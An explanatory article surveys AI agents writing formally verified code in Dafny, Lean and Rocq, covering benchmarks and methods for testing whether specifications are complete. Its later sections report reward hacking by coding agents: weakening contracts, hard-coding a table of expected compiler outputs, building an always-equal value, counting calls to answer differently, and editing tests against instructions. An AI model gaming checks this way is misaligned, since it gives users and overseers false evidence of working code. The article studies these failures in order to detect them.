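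A Lean proof usually takes more writing than a Dafny proof, but Lean shows what is left to prove after every step. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VERINA* that this suits language models, which can see where a proof went wrong and repair it, whereas a solver behaves like a black box. Langley says that once the theorem is right, the proof's contents hardly matter, as long as the proof exists. Long, ugly proofs are therefore acceptable, though a very complicated one can still exhaust the checker's memory, and people may have to realign proofs when the code changes.

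### Writing, checking and repairing

An agent working in any of these languages writes a program and its proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and revises. If it left out the third invariant in `Max`, Dafny would flag the second postcondition, and the agent could add the missing line and rerun the checker.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a complete Dafny file up to 20 times. After the first attempt, the system gives the model its previous attempt, the errors, and running notes on the lessons from all earlier attempts.

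The easiest way to satisfy a contract is to change it, so before running the verifier, AxDafny checks that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still in the file. It also rejects `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a fact without proof, and commands that switch checking off. If Dafny then accepts the file, a second model checks for subtler workarounds, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

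That second model is still needed because an agent could keep every original clause of `Max` and add `requires a.Length == 1`. The comparison of clauses would find nothing missing, but the contract would now cover only one-element arrays. Breen and colleagues used a stricter rule to score the results on their own benchmark, allowing no changes to the specification.

### What the benchmark scores measure

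A score for "verified code" may refer to any of three tasks: proving that given code meets a given contract, writing both the code and the proof for a given contract, or writing the contract, code and proof from a plain-language request. Models do best on the first task, where they are given both the code and the contract.

DafnyBench tests only proof writing. It consists of 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions removed, and the model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. Early systems scored 51% and 68%. In June 2026, AxDafny reached 92.7% using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 68.5% with a single attempt. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. The best earlier system scored 86.2% with a library of hand-picked proof hints and 76.2% without them.

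Writing both the program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. In the 2025 Vericoding benchmark, models received a formal specification and had to produce a program with a proof. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The gap suggests that satisfying a solver was easier for models than writing every step of a proof, but the problems also differed between the languages. These results are more than a year old.

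For a harder test, Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming competition problems into Dafny specifications. A model reviewed the specifications against the original problems, and the researchers corrected the 14 it flagged as wrong. They then compared AxDafny with a single attempt by GPT-5.5. They also compiled AxDafny's verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the competition's tests.

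| Difficulty | Problems | Verified, single attempt | Verified, AxDafny | Verified and passed the competition's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13 | 75 | 32 |
| Medium | 100 | 14 | 52 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 14 | Not reported |

Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The lack of wrong answers is an encouraging sign for the specifications, but when a program didn't finish a test, there was no answer to check.

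Part of the slowness comes from how Dafny translates programs into Python. The rest comes from under-specification, because the contracts defined the correct answer but set no limit on running time, and a slow, simple program is often easier to prove correct. A version of `Max` that compared every element with every other would satisfy the same contract, but it would make up to a trillion comparisons on an array of a million numbers.

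Starting from a request is closest to what a user does, and it has the oldest evidence. VERINA has 189 small problems in Lean, each with a description, reference code, a reference specification and tests. One problem asks for a function that removes the element at a given position in an array. Its postcondition has three parts: the new array is one element shorter, the elements before that position stay the same, and those after it move one place to the left. Ye and colleagues test each part with a wrong output. For example, only the second part rejects [2,2,4,5] when the correct output is [1,2,4,5].

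In 2025 OpenAI's o3, the best general model on the benchmark, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a successful proof for 4.9%, with one attempt at each. If success on each part were independent of the others, o3 would get all three right for only about 2% of problems. The best specialised proving model proved 11.2%, and repeated repair using Lean's error messages raised the proof success rate to as much as 20.1% after 64 rounds.

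The proof figures don't describe current models, which have since written millions of lines of checked Lean and Rocq. The specification figure may also be out of date, but this is harder to tell because newer work usually supplies the specification or has people supervise its writing. VERINA also made writing specifications easier than it would be in practice. Ye and colleagues found some of the original descriptions too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so they expanded them by hand, and the median description is now 110 words long.

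*TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), a newer study, did have a model write its own contracts, though from existing code rather than a request. Claude Sonnet 4 had to translate ten short Python functions into the language of the verifier Why3, add contracts, and repair its work up to ten times. It handled simple conditions easily but needed all ten attempts to verify a function that sums an array, and it failed on a basic sorting method. About half of its errors came from gaps in its knowledge, mainly of Why3's libraries. Ten functions and a model from 2025 are weak evidence about what agents can do now. The more lasting concern is that the model fell back on the simplest specification it could find when it couldn't prove a complex postcondition. An agent allowed to rewrite the contract can raise its success rate this way without improving the program.

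### Parts that verify separately

Dafny checks one method at a time. When another method calls `Max`, the verifier uses the contract of `Max` and ignores its body. A developer can rewrite the body without breaking the callers' proofs, but the contract has to include everything the callers need.

Suppose an agent gives `Max` only the first postcondition. `Max` passes verification, but a second method calls it to get the highest price in a list and then looks up the product with that price, which works only if the price is in the list. The contract doesn't guarantee that, so the second method fails verification even though the code of both methods is correct. If two agents write the methods separately, each can verify its own method against the contract it expects the other to have, and the mismatch appears only when they combine the methods.

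DafnyComp, a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tested models on programs made of several interacting functions. Models that did well on single functions did much worse on these, and fragile contracts were one of the causes. High scores on small problems therefore don't show that an agent can verify a whole application.

As with refinement types, such failures expose contracts that are too weak for the rest of the program. But nothing in the program calls the outermost function, the one the user asked for, so no other proof will fail if its contract is too weak.

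### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The largest recent projects avoid some of these problems by starting from existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the generated inputs to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests' requirements into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem covers one entry point and states that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed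 assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. A proof can't succeed until someone has fixed even the rare bugs that a fuzzer would probably miss.

The fuzz tests already defined which functions to call and which assertions to make, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. The requirement not to crash is also the same for every program, but it is weak. A library that reads images could get every colour wrong and still satisfy it. The guarantee also covers only the chosen entry points and depends on the accuracy of a model of the processor and Linux.

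The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to both OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. People can't review that much text and don't need to as long as the proof kernel checks it, but they do need to review the theorems and the models of the processor and the operating system.

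EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. The published material includes specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct, so the 239 entry points are a count of successes and don't give a success rate. Some of the theorems describe repaired code. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow triggered by certain inputs in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

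In at least one case, the project went beyond crashes, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. That theorem is much closer to what a user wants from a compression program, and Claude could prove it because a detailed standard already existed.

These proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the x86 chips in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first of its kind. Leip explains that a proof about compiled code, unlike one about source code, holds for the running program even if the compiler made mistakes. The approach also works for programs in any language.

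In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved more demanding properties of the main software library behind the messaging app Signal, again in compiled form and without changing its code. One theorem establishes forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages.

An agent wrote the specification in Lean under human guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so the proving agents couldn't succeed by weakening the theorem. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's behaviour. People have to read only the specifications and definitions, which are about 1/250 as long as the proofs, but 26,000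 lines of formal logic is still a lot to get right.

### Whether cheap proofs make verification ordinary

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann thought cost had kept it out. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Its 200,000-line proof took 20 person-years, or about half a day's work for every line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof, especially for developers, because users bear much of the cost.

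Models make formal verification more practical because they can write the proofs. A model may invent a step that doesn't follow, but the proof checker will reject it and the agent will try again. Kleppmann also expects demand for verification to grow, because a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. People would then read the code about as rarely as they now read compiler-generated machine code.

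The prediction about effort has held up well. Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. According to a presentation published by Lean (2026), this took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, while Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. Nobody did the same work without AI to test the estimate, but the 123-library project also supports the prediction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, concludes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream.

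Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people using AI found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026. These bugs qualify Kleppmann's claim that it is almost impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker because the checker is a small, verified program. Some worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to. In response, Breitner wrote a Lean checker that comes with its own formal proof. Lean's developers also recommend running several independent checkers on important proofs, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

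The more serious objection, which Kleppmann raises himself, is that once proofs are automatic, the difficulty becomes knowing whether the specification states the properties the user cared about. He still considers this progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and AI can help translate the specification into plain language for the user. He calls the risk of losing something in translation manageable, but the evidence that people are bad at spotting errors in specifications gives some reason to doubt that.

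Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the same shift in their work at a verification company. They discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had a model describe a software kit in Lean after a couple of short prompts and got 16 sets of fixes from it. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. The model chose what to describe and what to assume, and the proofs cover only that description.

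Kleppmann's comparison with compilers also leaves out the fact that a contract determines only what someone thought to include. Source code determines everything the finished program computes, so a programmer who trusts the compiler has little reason to read the machine code. The contracts for AxDafny's verified programs did not mention speed, so a program could satisfy its contract and still be too slow for its users.

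A specification's length partly determines how much work it takes. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9. But the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program only 38, so for some small tasks it may be easier to check the program than the specification.

For some tasks, an existing program can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating programs from Rocq into Lean. The tool reads the original program and generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so nobody has to write one for each program. The same idea could work for other changes that should preserve a program's behaviour, such as making it faster. The specification then includes any bugs in the original, but someone who asked for a faithful translation may want to keep them.

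The zlib standard and the OSS-Fuzz tests served the same purpose, and in each case people had spent years deciding what the software should do before the proof began. A user who asks an agent for a new program usually has only the request, so making proofs easier to produce helps that user much less until someone has turned the request into a good specification.

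## Testing whether a specification says enough

A user can test a specification before any program exists, because a postcondition only relates an input to an output. The user needs a few inputs with known right answers. For each input, the specification should accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, scores a specification for soundness and completeness using a set of tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. The specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every pair. A script then changes each correct output into several wrong ones, and the completeness score is the fraction of these altered pairs that the specification rejects.

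Both scores are estimates because T covers only a few inputs. Endres and colleagues measured a postcondition's strength by the buggy programs it rejected, so a person or a model had to write those programs first, whereas altering outputs requires no program.

### One changed connective

GPT-4's Dafny specification for the elements that two arrays have in common, which expert reviewers had rated strong, shows how the scores work. The specification forbids repeats in the result, and its main line is:

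```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x)
```

This means that if x is in the result, then x is in both arrays. In one test, the arrays are [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], so the right answer is [4,5]. Lahiri's script alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random one. The table shows three specifications checked against five such alterations.

| Output | `ensures true` | GPT-4's specification | The same with `<==>` |
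|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [4,5,9] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,7,5] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,4,5] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

All three specifications are sound on this test. GPT-4's specification rejects three of the five wrong answers, so it scores 0.6, as Lahiri reports. The two it accepts each leave out a common element, and it would accept the empty list for the same reason. Changing `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("if and only if") adds the missing requirement that any x in both arrays must also be in the result.

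The score depends on which wrong answers the script tries. The two-line postcondition for removing duplicates, for instance, doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], it rejects [3,4] and [1,3,4,9] but accepts [1,3,4,1]. If the script never inserted a number that was already in the list, this postcondition would get a perfect score. Altering a right answer can also produce another right answer. If order doesn't matter, [5,4] is as good as [4,5], and a specification shouldn't score lower for accepting it. Lahiri's rules avoid this problem because they never just reorder a list.

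No program can run the `forall x` above directly, so Lahiri uses Dafny to check it. The script replaces the method's body with lines that set the arrays to the test's inputs and the result to [4,5], and Dafny tries to verify the method. The script then substitutes a wrong answer, [4], and verification should fail. But a failure could also mean that the solver missed a proof that exists, so Lahiri tries wrong answers only after Dafny has verified the right ones. He argues that the two proofs are so similar that a failure on the wrong answer almost certainly means the specification rules it out.

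The script could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in a public dataset. With a few exceptions, those that reviewers had rated strong scored above 0.66 and those they had rated weak scored below it. At least three of those rated strong were incomplete. One was for a method that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a method could return any sufficiently large number and still satisfy it.

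The soundness check also caught a misreading. One request in the dataset was to remove duplicate numbers. GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each number, but the tests required removing every copy of any repeated number, so the specification failed. In three other cases, the specification was correct and the tests were wrong because someone had made mistakes copying them; one test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

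Some of the specifications the script couldn't handle are hard for solvers even on a single input. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, a solver has to rule out every divisor between 1 and 97.

### Wrong answers from wrong programs

Random changes to an output may not resemble the mistakes that people and models make, a problem Lahiri also raises in *Intent Formalization*. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gets many of its wrong answers from wrong programs. The benchmark has 1,006 programming contest problems, each with a specification in Verus and a correct program. For each problem, a language model writes five plausible but flawed versions of the program, and the researchers keep those that pass some tests and fail others. A mutation tool then makes small changes to the correct program. If the flawed programs don't produce enough different wrong answers, a script alters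 correct outputs directly.

This gives the median problem about 2,600 wrong answers, compared with at most 15 in Lahiri's experiment. Yes-or-no problems have far fewer, because each input has only one wrong answer.

A tool called Post2Exe translates postconditions into ordinary Rust programs that accept or reject a given pair of input and output. It can translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. People review the rest, such as those that range over infinitely many values.

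The process exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, although human experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or [-1,-1] if the number isn't there. The specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [-9,-8].

These tests still leave many specifications unchecked. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated 1,007 specifications from the benchmark into a form their own verifier could use, then ran the translations on the benchmark's right and wrong answers. The tests validated 658 of them. For the other 349, the tests took too long, didn't exist, or couldn't evaluate the specification. An agent compared 209 of these with the originals, checked the answers that two others accepted, and found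 no errors. Claude Opus 5.5 then took about 35 hours to prove that all the programs met their specifications. For problems of this size, getting a complete specification may now be harder than proving that a program meets it.

### Programs verified against almost nothing

Researchers often report the share of an AI system's programs that a verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verified but Vacuous* that this single figure obscures three separate properties, which they call surfaces.

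| Surface | What a check establishes | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier acceptance | The verifier accepts the program | A missing or trivial postcondition |
| Reference to the specification | At least one postcondition names a condition that the specification defines | A named condition that is too weak |
| Fidelity to the requirement | The specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | A requirement that no test covers |

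One example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification, in a separate file, defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`. If the method has no postcondition that mentions `MaxCorrect`, Dafny never checks the method against it. If a postcondition does mention it, but `MaxCorrect` requires only a non-negative result, a method that always returns 0 will verify. Testing `MaxCorrect` on the list [5,3,7] with the wrong answer 0 would expose the weakness, because the condition would accept that answer.

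To see how often such gaps occur, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem. The last two columns give shares of the verified programs.

| Benchmark | Verified | With any postcondition | With a postcondition that names a condition from the specification |
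|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, about 95% of the verified programs had no postcondition. For these programs, Dafny checked such things as whether the code finishes and stays within array bounds, but not whether it computes the right answer. A training process that rewarded verifier acceptance alone would have rewarded nearly all of them.

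The system did not instruct Opus to write postconditions, so the result is better evidence about the usual way of reporting success than about the system. Its example prompt showed a method without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Opus copied the pattern. Even so, 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. Verified programs without a postcondition passed more often than those with one, 94.2% against 80.2%. Vempaty and colleagues warn against concluding that postconditions do harm, because the model may have written them for harder problems.

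The 1.9% figure also understates how many programs had a meaningful specification. The `Max` contract in the section on verification-aware languages determines the answer exactly, but it would fail this check because its postconditions state the conditions directly instead of naming one from a separate file. A named condition that is always true, however, would pass. The 5.3% figure avoids the first problem and is still very low.

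Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. VCG also writes in Dafny, and a compiler translates the result into Rust. On the 208 problems of MBPP-Rust, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, but 124 of those programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed.

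A weak specification is only one possible cause of such a failure. The translation into Rust could have introduced an error, the tests could be wrong, or the program could have run out of time or memory, as many of AxDafny's verified programs did. Vempaty and colleagues don't break down the causes.

VeriContest's checks, including Post2Exe, come closer to measuring the specifications themselves. Of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also had a specification that passed these checks. The other 59% had specifications that were faulty by the benchmark's standard, which could mean a bad postcondition or a precondition that differs from the benchmark's. These specifications did no harm to the programs they came with, but they would be less useful for checking a later rewrite, because a weak postcondition could let a wrong version through.

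### Comparing code, annotations and description

Another way to check a specification is to compare it with a written description of the program. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares a program's code, its annotations (the preconditions and postconditions), and its docstring, which describes in plain language what the program does.

Clover makes six comparisons. Dafny verifies the code against the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 gets only one of the three items and tries to reconstruct another, and Clover compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes annotations from the docstring, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals. GPT-4 also writes new code from the annotations alone, and Clover runs the old and new code on five inputs. If the annotations for `Max` required only that no element exceed the result, GPT-4 might write a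 method that returns a number much larger than any element, and the two programs' outputs would differ.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty versions of each. The faulty versions had errors in the docstring, the annotations or the code, but Dafny accepted them all. With up to ten tries at each comparison, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs (87%) and none of the 240 faulty ones. With one try, it accepted 45 correct programs and no faulty ones.

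Some comparisons exposed far more faults than others. In one set of faulty versions, Sun and colleagues had weakened only the annotations. Writing new code from the annotations exposed only 26 of these 60 faults in a single try, probably because GPT-4 often guessed the intended function from an incomplete description. Writing new annotations from the docstring exposed all 60.

Clover also found errors that nobody had planted. Of 50 Dafny programs that people had translated from Python, 33 were within its scope. It rejected nine, of which six were faulty. In five, the docstring contradicted the precondition, for instance by allowing empty arrays that the precondition forbade. The sixth was meant to check whether one list occurs inside another, but its code sets the result to false just before it ends, so it always returns false. The postcondition doesn't rule this out because it has the form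 `true <== (...)`, which holds whatever the program does, since anything implies "true".

The programs are small and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the acceptance rates are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting limitation is that Clover needs a docstring precise enough to determine the output for every input, and a user's first request is rarely that precise.

### Proving that a task contradicts itself

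If the description and the tests contradict each other, no program can satisfy both. Coding agents given such a task often edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs instead of reporting the problem. Before an agent starts work, *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove that the conflict exists.

In SpecGuard, one agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a function in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, so that Lean can run the function on each test's input and compare the result with the expected answer. If they differ, Lean checks a proof that no program can both match the function and pass the tests.

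One task from Django, a web framework, required years to have four digits, so year 1 should appear as 0001. The researchers changed the test to expect 001. The Lean function adds leading zeros and returns 0001, so the proof needs only a short calculation.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests in this way for 349 tasks from SWE-bench. They compared SpecGuard with a simpler approach, in which a model reads the task and judges whether it contains a conflict. The simpler approach takes the majority of five such judgments. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

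| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Proved the conflict | 51.1% | – |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that it usually leaves difficult cases undecided, whereas the judge would clear them. A user who held back the undecided tasks as well as the flagged ones would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the unaltered ones. The results also depend on the model used. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts and proved 49.6%.

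Each proof is about the Lean translations, so it applies to the original task only if the translations are faithful. A manual audit of 60 proved conflicts classified 52 as faithful, 2 as weak and 6 as spurious. In one case, the altered test required the program to raise an error, but the Lean version of the task had no way to represent an error. The connecting code therefore reported a failed test regardless of what the test required. The verdict was correct, but the proof was vacuous because it didn't use the test's requirement.

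SpecGuard also ran on 22 conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub projects. It found nine and proved eight of them, wrongly cleared one task, and left twelve undecided.

SpecGuard looks for tests that no acceptable program can pass, which are an extreme case of an unsound specification. It can't detect tests that are too weak, because a weak test agrees with the description in every case it covers. But the formal specifications it generates along the way may help find them. Of the specifications generated for 187 of VERINA's small problems, Lean proved 180 (96%) equivalent to the human-written ones. VERINA's descriptions are detailed, which makes writing a correct specification easier than it would be from a user's request.

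### When every stand-in has the same error

All these checks compare a specification with something that stands in for the user's intent. Lahiri's scores and Post2Exe use tests, while Clover and SpecGuard use a written description. If the stand-in contains the same error as the specification, the specification passes.

Suppose a user wants to remove every number that appears more than once, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4]. One model writes the description, tests, annotations and code, but in all of them it keeps one copy of each number. Its specification accepts [1,2,3,4] and rejects every altered version of that output, so it is sound on the test and has a completeness score of 1. Clover can reconstruct each item from the others, and SpecGuard finds no conflict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that Clover can't detect an edge case missed by the docstring, annotations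 and code alike. They expected this to be rare and had not seen it in their experiments.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how a shared source can make agreement between models look stronger than it is. The study used the numerical criteria that decide who may join a clinical trial, such as age limits. One model wrote the criteria as a condition in Dafny, and another wrote a method that Dafny had to prove equivalent to that condition. When both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, the proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. The condition also passed every mutation test, in which Dafny has to reject deliberately altered versions of it.

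Maji then had the two models read the text separately. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, they agreed on only 59.3% of 91 documents. For 26.4%, they gave contradictory limits for the same quantity. Some of this disagreement arose because Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer implied limits. Where the models agreed, the conditions again passed every mutation test. Those tests altered the conditions the models had written, so they could show that a condition was precise but not that the models had read the document correctly.

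Even when the models disagreed, the study couldn't show which one was right, because it had no correct answers to compare them with. For a user's own request, the user has to supply the correct answers.

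## Agents that pass the check without doing the task

An agent has three main ways to pass a check without doing the task. It can fit its program to the cases it sees, alter the check, or satisfy the wording of a specification that leaves something out. Suppose a user wants every repeated number removed from a list, and the only test uses the input [1,2,3,2,4]. The agent could pass by writing a program that always returns [1,3,4], or by deleting the test. If the check is Lahiri's postcondition instead, the program could return [1,3,4,1] for the same input and still pass, even though 1 appears twice.

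Programs were satisfying weak specifications without doing the intended task long before coding agents existed. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, recall that GenProg, an early system for automatic program repair, was given the task of sorting a list and returned an empty one, because the check tested only whether the output was in order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scoring rule that gave full marks for retrieving all the relevant material from a code repository, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning the whole repository. The author withdrew the rule a day later. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe an optimizer meant to balance the load between the "experts" in a language model, the parts that each handle some of the input. It improved its score by sending some experts nothing.

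Proofs would not have helped with the first two. An empty list really is in order, and the whole repository does contain everything relevant.

### A gap between visible and hidden tests

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how much a passing test suite overstates what an agent has built. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference version is about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run as it works. Each visible test covers one feature. The held-out tests combine features but add no requirements beyond the specification. For a SQL database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a single held-out query may need all three. SpecBench measures the overstatement as a gap, which is the percentage of visible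 tests the finished program passes minus the percentage of held-out tests it passes.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores with each of the three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. The worst gaps were on the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, but size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

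In one task, Codex had to write a compiler for the C language. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler looked up each program in this table and produced code that printed the saved output, so it couldn't compile anything new. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, one of the largest gaps between the two sets.

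Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run chose whichever version had the highest visible score, so it chose the table.

Longer search doesn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap grew in the later steps. An earlier study by the same group found a similar pattern with code for graphics processors, which agents could make faster in isolation without speeding up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with an isolated speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26 points after 10 steps and 58 points after 100. The researchers also had agents review their own history for signs of hacking whenever the visible score improved. This cut the rate of apparent gains without real ones from 79% to 59% on the graphics code, but raised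 it from 44% to 65% on a set of algorithm problems.

### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues count any gap in pass rates as reward hacking, but ordinary bugs can also produce one. Suppose each feature works in 95% of the situations where a program needs it, and the failures are independent. Bugs alone would then produce an 18-point gap between tests of one feature, which pass 95% of the time, and tests that need five features, which pass 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

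Most of the evidence from SpecBench points towards failures of this ordinary kind. Zhao and colleagues inspected the generated programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. A more typical failure was a SQL database that handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that didn't share information. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and the researchers say the agent was not deliberately hacking. Weaker models also had larger gaps between their visible and held-out pass rates, as one would expect if they were worse at making features work together.

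The researchers also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed against an outside test suite, under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. Nobody had optimised this compiler for SpecBench, so gaming the visible tests can't explain the gap. The outside suite checked only that valid programs ran correctly, and nothing had pushed the agent to handle invalid ones.

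A large gap is bad for a user who doesn't read the code, whatever the cause. But the right remedy depends on the cause, because better tests should help an agent that lacked information more than one that couldn't do the task. Zhao and colleagues tried improving the visible tests by adding combinations of features, while keeping the tasks and the held-out tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

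### Tests that contradict the request

Shortcuts are easier to identify when no program that follows the specification can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing benchmarks, creating conflicts with the written task much like those SpecGuard tries to prove. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one, so that f(2), for example, has to equal both 4 and 5. The instructions told agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass broke the instructions.

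GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 altered tasks from SWE-bench when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two assertions contradicted each other. On 103 contest problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Part of that difference may be because the model had no tools on the contest problems and so couldn't edit the tests.

Some of the methods were ingenious. On one task, GPT-5 created a value that counts as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory assertions both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time. On the tasks with contradictory assertions, though, the Claude models got more than 79% of their passes by editing the tests.

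An agent that edits a wrong test may still have written the right program. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored an assertion that had been altered to be wrong, and added a comment correctly explaining how Python treats classes. It disobeyed its instructions, but many users would prefer that to a program that fits the wrong test. Gabor and colleagues make a similar point. ImpossibleBench's percentages are therefore a better measure of how often agents disobey than of how often the user ends up with bad code.

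More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, whereas they had smaller gaps in SpecBench. The two studies used different models, but this contrast would be expected if SpecBench mostly measures how well programs generalise and ImpossibleBench measures willingness to take a shortcut.

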